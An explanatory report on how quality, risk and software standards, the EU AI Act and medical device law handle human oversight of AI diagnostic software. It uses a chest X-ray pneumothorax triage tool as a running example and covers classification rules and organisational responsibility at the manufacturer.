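# Human oversight of AI in healthcare: what standards require of competent personnel and organisational responsibility

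## Human oversight and the standards for medical software

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that a person monitors the system in use and can disregard, override or stop it. In healthcare that person is usually a clinician, and the system is usually software that reads a scan, a heart tracing or a blood result and suggests what it shows. Companies that sell such software in the European Union must comply with its medical device law, and they do so largely by following a few international standards on quality, risk and software engineering. These standards cover management, responsibilities and staff competence at length, but contain very little about the clinician who looks at one result and concludes that the software is wrong. The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, requires that someone be able to do this, which raises the question of how far competent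 staff and sound organisation can substitute for that person.

One example of medical software is a tool that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air getting between the lung and the chest wall. A small pneumothorax may heal by itself, but a large one can kill quickly unless someone lets the air out. The tool receives every chest X-ray a hospital takes, flags those with signs of a pneumothorax and moves them up the radiologist's reading list. Its intended purpose (the use, users and patients for which the manufacturer offers it) is to flag suspected cases in adults for a radiologist, who reads every image, flagged or not, and writes the report. The tool sometimes flags a fold of skin that looks like the edge of a lung. It also sometimes misses a real collapse, which is worse because nothing on the screen prompts a second look and the image may wait for hours at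 the bottom of the list.

Giving the radiologist the last word is not enough to make her oversight effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derive four conditions that an overseer has to meet. She needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The radiologist has it if her report determines what is done, but not if the emergency department acts on the flag before she has opened the image. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it. For the radiologist, this includes being able to tell a skin fold from a lung edge and knowing on which images the tool does badly. She needs self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which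 includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that may be so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it. She also needs fitting intentions, which means she is trying to catch the tool's errors and not merely to get through her list.

Sterz and colleagues' argument is conceptual rather than empirical, and they offer it as one workable account among several. It shows how many things must go right at once for oversight to work. They also usefully exclude general performance monitoring and engineering decisions from oversight, even where the same person does them. A quality manager who reviews the tool's error rate every month is doing valuable work, but she is not overseeing the tool in this sense.

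### Three things a rule can demand

A safety rule for the X-ray tool can apply to the software process, to people and organisations, or to individual decisions. A rule about the process requires the company to write down what the tool has to do, analyse what could go wrong, test, control changes and keep records. A rule about people and organisations requires both the company and the hospital to name a senior person who answers for safety and to give every task an owner who is competent to do it. The standards define competence as the ability to do the task, shown by education, training, skills and experience. A rule about individual decisions requires that a particular person looking at a particular X-ray can see when the tool is wrong and act on it.

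A company can follow a good process and still sell a tool whose flags nobody can dismiss. Even if a hospital trains all its radiologists, it may give them too many images to have time to question the tool. Each demand also needs different evidence. An auditor can check a process from its test records and a person's competence from her training file, but these records don't provide much evidence of whether she will catch an error on a night shift. To find out, somebody has to watch people use the tool when it is wrong, especially because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny.

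The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues divide along similar lines. Training mostly improves epistemic access, while staffing and workload affect self-control. Causal power depends on how the manufacturer designs the tool and how the hospital fits it into its routine, and training cannot provide it. Rules about competence therefore cover a fairly large part of what effective oversight needs, but the rest depends on design and working conditions.

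### Therac-25

The best-known episode in the history of this emphasis on process is a series of radiation accidents involving the Therac-25, a computer-controlled cancer treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three died of their injuries. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that physically prevented an overdose, but on the Therac-25 the company relied on software for much of that protection. One programmer had written the software over several years with little documentation, and the company's safety analysis had left out software errors.

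In one accident, in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within a few seconds. The software did not register the change properly. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, along with a reading that suggested an underdose. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators were used to doing because the machine halted often, and the patient received a second overdose.

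Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993, warned against attributing them to just one or two bugs. They blamed the company's poor documentation, weak quality assurance, insufficient testing of the software by itself and overconfidence in it. Such arguments added to the demand for controlled software processes, and IEC 62304, the standard for the life cycle of medical software, has met much of that demand since 2006. But the Tyler accident was also a failure of oversight. The operator was present and trained, and she had the causal power to stop the treatment, but she had almost no epistemic access because everything on her screen was misleading. Better software engineering might have removed the fault, and a better display might have let her catch it. The standards that followed dealt with these two remedies in separate documents.

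### Standards, and who has to follow them

A standard is a document of requirements or methods that a committee of experts writes and a recognised body publishes. Most standards for medical software come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. They mostly cover ways of working, and none sets the proportion of collapsed lungs that detection software must find.

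ISO 13485, a typical standard, describes a quality management system: the documented responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to control the quality of its products or services. At the X-ray company, this system would specify who approves a new version of the tool, which tests must come first, where the results go and who reads complaints from hospitals. Top management, the person or group directing the company at the highest level, is responsible for whether the system works.

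In the EU, a standard gains legal weight when the European Commission cites its European version in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. It then becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and notified bodies start by assuming the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Notified bodies are organisations that EU member states designate to assess medical devices before companies may sell them. The European Commission's *CEN-CENELEC Technical Committees / Bodies for healthcare standards, and their harmonised standards* (2024) lists the European versions of ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 (the standard on risk) for the two EU regulations on devices, the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and its counterpart for laboratory tests, the IVDR.

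The AI Act uses the same mechanism. According to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, as far as the standards cover them. That range includes Article 14, which requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it, but not Article 26, which contains the hospital's duties. A hospital therefore cannot rely on these standards for a presumption that it has assigned competent overseers.

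The manufacturer is the company legally responsible for the device, and the AI Act calls it the provider. The hospital is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The MDCG (2025), the Medical Device Coordination Group of member-state representatives, points out in its guidance on how the laws fit together that "deployer" does not mean the same as "user" in the device regulations, where a user is the professional or lay person who handles the device. In the example, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is the user. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices* explains that the manufacturer builds an interface through which users can understand and override the output, and supplies instructions on the system's limits, while the deployer makes sure that its staff can exercise oversight. The X-ray company therefore decides whether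 a radiologist can dismiss a flag, and the hospital decides who reads the images, what training they get and how many they have to read in an hour.

The table below sets five standards and the AI Act against the three demands.

| Document | Addressed to | A sound process | Competent people in an accountable organisation | A person able to intervene in a single decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485, quality management | Mainly manufacturers and their suppliers | Yes, from design to complaints | Yes, at length: top management, defined responsibilities, competent staff | No |
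| ISO 14971, risk management | Manufacturers | Yes, from hazard analysis to experience after sale | Yes: top management sets the policy on acceptable risk, and competent people do the work | Only if the manufacturer chooses a person's check as a safety measure |
| IEC 62304, software life cycle | Manufacturers | Yes, in most detail, and more of it where failure could do more harm | Little; it relies on the quality management system | No |
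| IEC 62366-1, usability | Manufacturers | Yes, including tests with intended users | Little about staff; it deals with what users know and what training they need | Indirectly: if safety depends on an override, users must be able to work it |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | Any organisation that makes or uses AI | Yes, for AI risks and impacts | Yes: leadership, roles, competence | Not as a fixed requirement; the organisation selects its own controls |
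| AI Act | Manufacturers and deployers | Yes | Yes, including competent overseers at the deployer | Yes |

Most of the column on competence and organisation is filled, but only the AI Act has a plain yes in the last column. ISO/IEC 42001 is the only standard here that a hospital could adopt for its own use of AI, though certification covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular tool is safe.

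### Whether the standards already cover oversight

A column with few entries does not necessarily mean that something is missing. The device industry holds that the existing rules are enough. The consultancy Donawa reports that the trade associations MedTech Europe, COCIR and DIGITALEUROPE told the Commission's president that the MDR and IVDR already set rigorous requirements for safety and performance, and that the AI Act adds complexity and paperwork without raising the required level of either. These associations have an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but there is a serious technical argument for their position.

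Medical software standards address human oversight through risk control, which is any measure that reduces the probability or severity of harm from a device. Under ISO 14971, a company that makes an X-ray tool has to list the ways the tool could hurt a patient, and a missed pneumothorax will be near the top. A radiologist who reads every image lowers that risk, so her reading is a risk control, and the company must verify that it has put the measure in place and that it works. IEC 62366-1 adds tests of whether radiologists can do their part on the actual screen. On this view, nobody needs a separate rule about oversight, because it is one safety measure among others and companies will identify where it is needed through the ordinary process.

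The MDCG gives this view some official support by accepting that manufacturers can treat human oversight as a risk management measure. In its example of robotic surgery, a surgeon who watches the robot may have various options to override it, but the design should not permit intervention at critical points of a highly autonomous operation if that would put the patient at risk. This is a good argument for leaving oversight to risk management, since a rule that a human can always intervene would sometimes do harm. Knott, Krebs and Kerscher (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, likewise remark that Article 14 aligns naturally with the defined responsibilities and authorities of quality management. However, they say this only in passing, in a review about administrative software, and defining a responsibility does not ensure that someone can carry it out.

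The opposite view is that there is a gap. In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), a team of AI specialists, radiologists and lawyers, compared the two laws article by article. Their case was a tool that sorts prostate scans and gives the final diagnosis for the clearest negatives, which no radiologist sees. They sorted the duties that apply once such a product is on the market into ten groups and assessed which law was dominant in each. The two laws were balanced on planning for post-market surveillance. The AI Act was strongly dominant on human oversight, for which they found only a partial counterpart in the MDR, in a general clause on software. The duties they list include assigning competent, supported people to oversight and making sure they can understand, interpret, override and interrupt the system.

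Shojaei and colleagues compared the two regulations but not the standards, and the industry's technical argument depends on two of those standards, ISO 14971 and IEC 62366-1. The standards under the MDR could still address human oversight even though the MDR does not. However, the MDCG does not go as far as the industry. In guidance that is not legally binding, it notes that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and it names human oversight among the things that manufacturers must add to their existing quality management systems.

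Much of the disagreement arises because ISO 14971 allows a measure that Article 14 requires. Under ISO 14971, the X-ray company may rely on the radiologist, but it need not give her any power over the output if other measures reduce the risk enough. A second difficulty is what counts as a use error, because IEC 62366-1 excludes device malfunctions from the term. When the tool misses a collapsed lung and the radiologist, reassured, misses it too, the company can record a software failure, a reader failure or both, and only some of those classifications lead it to test how people behave when the tool is wrong. The manufacturer's standards also do not bind the hospital, where most of the conditions for good oversight are set. The industry is therefore largely right about design, but the standards still leave a gap, narrower than the table suggests, in guaranteeing that users can intervene and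 in setting the deployer's duties.

Standards bodies have not settled the matter either. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation, are writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act in a joint committee. Värri, of Tampere University, lists the standards' subjects as risk management, cybersecurity, quality management, datasets, a trustworthiness framework and conformity assessment. Human oversight is not listed separately and will probably fall under the trustworthiness framework. The JRC, the Commission's research service, found that the work was going more slowly than expected because the committees struggled to agree on the content. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed it up. The Act's duties for medical devices have moved to August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU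 AI Act*. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to ensure more transparency in how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

CEN and CENELEC have been looking for gaps in the standards for healthcare. Their gap analysis of December 2025 still lacked the chapter that should map existing standards to the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Healthcare and Health and Safety*, part of the 2026 work programme, gives an advisory group the task of writing a comprehensive report on where existing standards are enough, where international standards should become European ones, and where a gap requires a new standard. No final report seems to have come out by early December 2026. Until one does, the X-ray company has to work out for itself how ISO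 14971 and IEC 62366-1 map to Article 14, and persuade its notified body that the mapping is right.

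## Which rules apply, and how a clinician's role changes them

Before the X-ray company maps its standards to Article 14, it has to establish that Article 14 applies to its tool. It needs to know whether the tool is a medical device, which risk class the tool falls into, where it will be sold, and who counts as the manufacturer and the deployer. The first two answers depend on the market, because the EU and the United States define medical devices and their risk classes differently.

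In the EU, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring individual patients, and it does more with the data than store, send or display them. A program that searches chest X-rays for a collapsed lung is a device, but one that only lists them by time of arrival is not. Some products have both functions. After the EU revised its guidance on medical software, the consultancy Emergo by UL advised makers of modular software to check that each module has a clearly defined intended purpose.

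The product's class determines who checks it before sale. The EU classes are I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of class I software declare its compliance themselves, but a notified body must assess software in class IIa or above. The roles of manufacturer and deployer are usually clear, but a hospital that builds its own tool, or uses a purchased one for a new purpose, may take on a manufacturer's duties.

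### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

Under the AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess that device. Almost all medical AI currently meets this condition because, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz notes, virtually no medical software is in class I. The oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems.

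The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally set. The MDR and IVDR stay in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which lists the product laws that apply together with the Act, so the Act will bind the X-ray company directly. Only machinery moved to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly and the product law has to incorporate its requirements.

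The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that AI which only assists users no longer automatically counts as one. This change does not apply to the X-ray tool, even if it only assists a radiologist, because the tool is a medical device in its own right.

If the company lawfully sells one unit of the tool before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption covers all operators, including hospitals. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the tool on new images might count as a substantial modification,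 depending on what the company planned for. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether a public hospital is a public authority in this sense may depend on national law.

The company follows a single assessment procedure, the one in the MDR, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, as part of it. Notified bodies for medical devices can do this if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The company can also add the quality management that the Act requires to the system it already runs.

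The amendment created a way to remove overlap between the two laws. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify which of the AI Act's requirements it will limit for which products. Either Parliament or the Council can block these detailed rules. The Commission may limit a requirement only where the product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including Article 14. It does not cover Article 26, so the Commission cannot use it to relieve hospitals of their duties under that article.

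The Commission would also find it hard to justify limiting Article 14. Shojaei and colleagues found only a partial counterpart to human oversight in the MDR. Risk management is a much more likely candidate for limits because device law covers it thoroughly. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining risk and quality management under the two laws by 1 August 2027. It must also ask the standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with both laws.

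### The duty to support AI literacy

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has imposed a staff competence duty on providers and deployers of all AI systems, whatever the class of the software. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The version that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026 requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. They must consider these people's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people on whom they will use the AI. Under the 2026 version, they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

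Law firms' summaries of this change differ. White & Case describe a duty to support "a sufficient level" of literacy, a phrase that does not appear in the adopted article. Providers and deployers keep their own duty, though Cooley's summary describes it as shifting to the Commission and member states. The Commission and member states have gained a duty to support and facilitate the efforts of providers and deployers.

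The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones in particular. This is persuasive for a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails, but less so for a hospital whose radiologists read X-rays alongside a detection tool. Until August 2028, the AI Act requires the hospital only to take some steps to help its radiologists understand the tool. A sensible training course would probably be enough, even without proof that anyone learned from it. The stronger requirement, that overseers actually have the necessary competence, is in Article 26 and takes effect with the other high-risk duties.

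### The proposed revision of device law

The AI Act may stop applying directly to medical devices before its high-risk duties begin. In December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the MDR and IVDR. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) explains in *Medical devices*, written for the European Parliament's research service, that an evaluation had found that the current rules caused unnecessary costs, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients. The summary in the Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) puts the expected savings at €3.3 billion a year.

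According to Gleiss Lutz, the proposal would move both device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's annex. Articles 14 and 26 would then no longer apply directly to medical AI, and any replacements would have to be in device law. The 2026 amendment gives some idea of what those replacements might be. Under its recitals, the laws in Section B are expected to include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. For machinery, the amendment adds requirements on the provider's quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Neither list includes Article 26. If medical devices followed the same pattern, the manufacturer would still have to design the X-ray tool for oversight, but the hospital would no longer have to assign competent overseers unless device law separately required it.

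The health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, defended the move in October 2026 as a way to bring all the AI rules into device law for clarity and coherence, according to *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*, from the Romanian news site Calea Europeană. The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the position would remove duplicate requirements and ask the Commission for tailored AI rules through delegated acts. The committee also wants healthcare institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which could preserve at least part of what Article 26 provides.

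On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable. The full Parliament is expected to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council can then begin. The X-ray company can't yet know which law will contain its oversight duties in 2028. Designing the tool so that a radiologist can understand and dismiss a flag is a safe choice under either law.

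The proposal also affects competence requirements inside the company. Every manufacturer must have access to a person responsible for regulatory compliance, and the MDR currently sets out that person's qualifications in detail. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that the proposal would drop those details and reduce surveillance audits to one every two years. Companies would have more freedom to decide who is competent, and outside auditors would check their decisions less often.

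### ISO 13485 as law in the United States

The US has no federal counterpart to Articles 14 and 26. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates device makers and largely leaves hospitals and the medical profession to decide how clinicians use the devices. The main organisational rule for device makers is the Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026. The FDA had kept its own detailed quality rules since the 1990s, but the new regulation incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 by reference, which makes the text of the standard legally binding.

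An X-ray company that sells in the US must therefore, by law, give top management the responsibilities in ISO 13485 and employ competent staff. In the EU, a company may show by other means that it complies with the law. The FDA added some requirements, such as those on complaint records and labelling, and US law prevails where it conflicts with the standard. A company does not need an ISO 13485 certificate, and having one does not exempt it from FDA inspection. The change brings US and European rules for the company closer together, but it adds no rules about the radiologist.

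### How the EU classes take account of the clinician

In EU law, a competent clinician's role matters mainly in how software is classified. Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the MDR, sets the class of most medical software. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, quotes the rule as placing software in class IIa if it is "intended to provide information which is used to take decisions" on diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The law firm Osborne Clarke observes that this broad wording has often put software in a higher class than its makers expected.

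Rule 11 assumes that somebody uses the software's information to take a decision, but the class does not depend on how much that person contributes. Read literally, it could put any tool that looks for pneumothorax in class III, because a wrong decision about a large one can kill. The MDCG softened this in its guidance by drawing on a 2014 scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The scheme separates software by how much its output contributes to a decision. Software "informs" if it gives a clinician background or options that do not trigger any immediate action. It "drives" if its output guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting urgent cases from others. The top category is software that itself diagnoses or treats, which in effect makes the decision. The scheme also grades the patient's situation as critical, serious or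 non-serious. The MDCG matched the combinations to the EU classes as follows.

| Patient's situation | Software informs | Software drives | Software diagnoses or treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

In a critical situation, the clinician's share in the decision can lower the class by two steps. In a non-serious one it has no effect, and it never takes software in the table below IIa. The difference between classes is substantial, because notified bodies examine the technical documentation of every class III device but only a sample of those in class IIa. (These classes have nothing to do with the software safety classes in IEC 62304, which determine how thoroughly a company must document its development work.)

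The scheme gives credit for the role that the manufacturer describes. If the manufacturer states that a radiologist reads every image, the notified body can check that the design and instructions fit this description, but it classifies the tool before any hospital has decided how many images the radiologist will read in an hour. There is still a good argument for the credit, because a radiologist who examines each image independently catches some of the tool's errors and so makes it less dangerous. The credit is too generous when the radiologist tends to agree with the tool, and the classification rules include no measurement of how often that happens.

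The December 2025 proposal would also change Rule 11. According to Gleiss Lutz, software for diagnosis, treatment and similar purposes would generally start in class I, with higher classes for more dangerous uses. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that a Commission official said the aim is to match the class to clinical risk and keep software from being classed too high. This could affect oversight even if the MDR stayed in Section A. Software that dropped to class I would no longer need assessment by a notified body, so it would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act, and the duties in Articles 14 and 26 would not apply.

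COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging companies, argues in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" in the new wording are still too open to interpretation. In one of its alternatives, software for situations with a risk of death or serious deterioration would be in class IIb, but in IIa if a healthcare professional oversees its use. This would put the clinician's role into the law, whereas at present it appears only in guidance. It would also worsen the weakness of the present approach, because the clause sets no test of what counts as oversight. A company could obtain the lower class by stating in the intended purpose that a radiologist oversees the tool, and the tool's errors would then receive less outside scrutiny before radiologists used it.

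### The US exemption for decision support

American law goes further than EU law by excluding some software from the definition of a medical device if a clinician can review the reasons for its recommendations. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which sets four conditions. The software must not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or devices such as heart monitors. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support a healthcare professional or provide her with recommendations. It must also let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she makes a decision about a patient.

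A program that helps doctors treat pneumothorax could meet all four. It might take the radiologist's written finding, the patient's age and the symptoms, then list the treatments that a published guideline allows and show the passages that support each one. The doctor can check the list against the guideline and choose a different treatment. Such a program could reach hospitals without FDA review, and the quality regulation would not apply to it either.

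The FDA interprets the conditions in guidance, which it revised in January 2026. In the previous version, from 2022, it considered software that gave one specific answer to be outside the exemption, partly because a single answer is more likely than a list of options to cause automation bias. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It still expects the company to explain in plain language what the software does, which data it uses and how well it has performed in tests, and to point out missing or unusual information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions is also less likely to qualify for the exemption, since a doctor who must act within minutes may have no time to examine the reasons for a recommendation.

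The fourth condition resembles the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. It concerns what the software enables the clinician to do, so a company can satisfy it with a clear explanation that busy doctors rarely open. The test does not cover self-control or fitting intentions. The FDA has therefore moved towards trusting clinicians more, without asking for evidence that they use the opportunity to disagree. For low-risk advice, this is probably a reasonable way to save effort.

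### Classifying two versions of the X-ray tool

Suppose the company offers its tool in two versions. The first flags suspected cases for a radiologist who reads every image. The second issues the final report itself when it finds nothing abnormal, and sends only the remaining images to a radiologist.

| Question | Flags cases for a radiologist | Issues normal reports alone |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a medical device? | Yes, in the EU and the US | Yes, in the EU and the US |
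| What does the output do? | Drives the next step | Makes the diagnosis |
| EU class under the present Rule 11 | Probably IIb | III if the situation is critical, IIb if it is serious |
| High-risk under the AI Act from August 2028? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the US exemption apply? | No, it analyses an image | No, it analyses an image |
| Likely US route | Class II, as triage software | A new device type or full premarket approval |

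Taking the radiologist out raises the EU class by one step, but so does judging the patient's situation to be more severe. A product much like the second version already exists. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained an EU class IIb certificate for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. That class fits the MDCG's table only if the patient's situation counts as serious rather than critical. Most people with a normal X-ray are in no immediate danger, but a patient whose collapsed lung the software has missed may well be, and no radiologist will see that image.

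Both versions fail the first condition of the US exemption, and adding explanations on the screen cannot change that. The radiologist's role still affects which type of device the tool is. The FDA has a class II type for software that prioritises images, and its definition excludes software that removes cases from the reading queue. The first version fits this type because the radiologist still reads every image. The second does not fit because it removes normal images from her queue, so the company could not rely on earlier triage tools as a precedent. It would have to ask the FDA to create a new type or seek full premarket approval, which usually requires more evidence.

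A hospital can also turn the first version into the second. If it is short of radiologists, it might report unflagged images as normal without a proper reading, a purpose the manufacturer never claimed. Under Article 16 of the MDR, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations, and Article 25 of the AI Act can similarly make the hospital the provider. The amended Article 25 obliges the original company to help a new provider, for instance by disclosing the tool's known limitations and failure modes. Even with that help, few hospitals could carry out a manufacturer's duties. The change may also happen without a formal decision, as tired radiologists spend less and less time on unflagged images.

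## Assigning responsibility inside the company that makes the software

The company will keep changing the X-ray tool's software after the first sale, whichever version it sells. It may retrain the tool on new images, lower the threshold for flagging a case, or move the button that dismisses a flag. A change reaches patients only when somebody in the company releases it. ISO 13485, ISO 14971, the MDR and the AI Act each set some of the rules for how the company chooses that person and who can stop a release.

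### What top management has to do itself

Clause 5 of ISO 13485 assigns its duties to top management, which in a company of sixty people probably means the chief executive and a few directors. In a large company it need not mean the board. If the quality management system covers only part of an organisation, top management means the people who direct that part, according to a note in the usual definition, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces. A maker of X-ray machines with a separate software division could therefore treat the division's head as top management, even though that person is also responsible for the division's sales.

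Clause 5.1 requires top management to show evidence of its commitment by telling staff why legal and customer requirements matter, setting a quality policy, making sure that the company has quality objectives, holding reviews and providing resources. Clause 5.2 requires it to make sure that the company identifies and meets the legal and customer requirements. Clause 5.3 requires the policy to suit the company's purpose and include a commitment to comply and to keep the system effective. Clause 5.4 requires measurable objectives. An objective has to be something the company can fail to meet, such as investigating every hospital's report of a missed pneumothorax within two working days, whereas "Patient safety comes first" could go in the policy. If the head of quality says that meeting this objective takes two more people and the chief executive refuses to hire them, the chief executive is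 responsible for that refusal as a decision about resources under clause 5.1.

Under clause 4.2 of ISO 14971, top management must also provide resources and competent people for risk management, review at planned intervals whether the process still works, and define a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk. The policy has to take account of the law, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of those affected. The risk management plan for the X-ray tool then sets the criteria for that particular product, based on the policy.

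Suppose that a retrained version of the tool finds 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs in the company's test set, up from 90, but wrongly flags 80 of every 1,000 normal X-rays, up from 40. More patients would get an early flag, but radiologists would see twice as many false ones and might begin to dismiss flags without reading them. A policy can't settle this trade-off by itself, but it can require the company to write down the limit on false flags before anyone has seen the results or promised a hospital a delivery date. It can also rule out some reasons for accepting a risk. In the EU, a policy could not let the company stop reducing risks because further safety is expensive, since the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce them as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

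### Authority and independence

Clause 5.5.1 of ISO 13485 matters most for releases. It requires top management to define, document and communicate responsibilities and authorities. Top management must also document how the people who manage, perform and verify work affecting quality relate to one another, and ensure that they have the independence and authority they need. Being responsible for a task does not by itself give someone authority over a release. A test engineer may be responsible for reporting that the new version fails on images from portable X-ray machines, but that version could still be released unless she or someone she reports to has the authority to hold it.

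The standard doesn't define independence or require a separate reporting line. The American rules have become weaker in one respect. The FDA's old quality regulation required every design review to include somebody with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485, which has since replaced most of that regulation, requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, but not such a person. The X-ray company would still do well to include one, since bringing a colleague from another project to a meeting takes little effort.

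Top management must then appoint a member of management as management representative under clause 5.5.2. The representative reports to top management on how well the quality management system works, promotes awareness of the requirements among staff, and makes sure that the company documents its processes. The representative holds the post "irrespective of other responsibilities", so the standard would allow the company to appoint the head of development, who would then report on a system that exists partly to check their own work. The head of quality is the more sensible choice.

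Clause 5.6 covers the management review, in which top management examines the whole system at planned intervals. The inputs include feedback, complaints, reports to authorities, audit results, measurements of processes and products, corrective and preventive actions, and new legal requirements. The outputs are decisions on improvements and resources. Human oversight is not among the listed inputs, but the company can include it in product monitoring by measuring how often radiologists dismiss flags, how long unflagged images wait, and how many missed cases the radiologist also missed. If the dismissal rate drops to almost nothing, the tool may have improved or radiologists may have stopped questioning it, and the directors should want to know which. Many companies hold the review once a year. If this company does so and releases an update every month, each review would cover twelve versions,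 eleven of them already replaced.

### The person responsible for regulatory compliance

ISO 13485 requires the company to appoint a management representative but otherwise lets it choose its own posts. In the EU, Article 15 of the MDR also requires every manufacturer to have at least one person within its organisation who is responsible for regulatory compliance. This person needs either a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science plus at least one year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices, or four years of such experience without a degree. Micro and small enterprises (broadly, those with fewer than fifty employees) may instead use someone outside the company who is permanently and continuously at their disposal.

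For a product like the X-ray tool, she has to ensure that:

- somebody has properly checked the device's conformity, under the quality management system, before the company releases it;
- the technical documentation and the EU declaration of conformity exist and are up to date;
- the company meets its duties on surveillance after sale;
- the company reports serious incidents and safety-related corrective actions to the authorities.

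If several people share the role of person responsible for regulatory compliance, the company must set out in writing who covers what. Anyone in this role must ensure that particular legal duties are met. They may also be the management representative, a separate job that involves reporting on whether the quality management system works.

Article 15 doesn't expressly give the person responsible for regulatory compliance a veto. But she can hardly ensure a check before release if the developers can send an update to hospitals without her knowledge, so a company that takes the article seriously will require her confirmation before each release. The article also provides that she must suffer no disadvantage within the organisation for properly fulfilling her duties, whether or not she is an employee. This should protect her from being dismissed or denied a promotion for delaying a release. The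 protection doesn't extend to the test engineer or the head of quality unless one of them holds the role, and it doesn't prevent a director from overruling her.

One year's experience is also a low requirement for someone who has to judge whether a retrained neural network still conforms. Article 15 does not require knowledge of AI, so the person in this role will usually depend on others for the technical judgement.

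### Article 17 of the AI Act

From August 2028, Article 17 of the AI Act will require the X-ray company to have a quality management system that covers subjects from design control and testing to data management and incident reporting. The last item in the article's list, point (m), is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for all the others. A company with good ISO 13485 records will already have most of this, but it usually has no one responsible for the training data, for monitoring a model whose performance may drift, or for the AI Act's reports to authorities.

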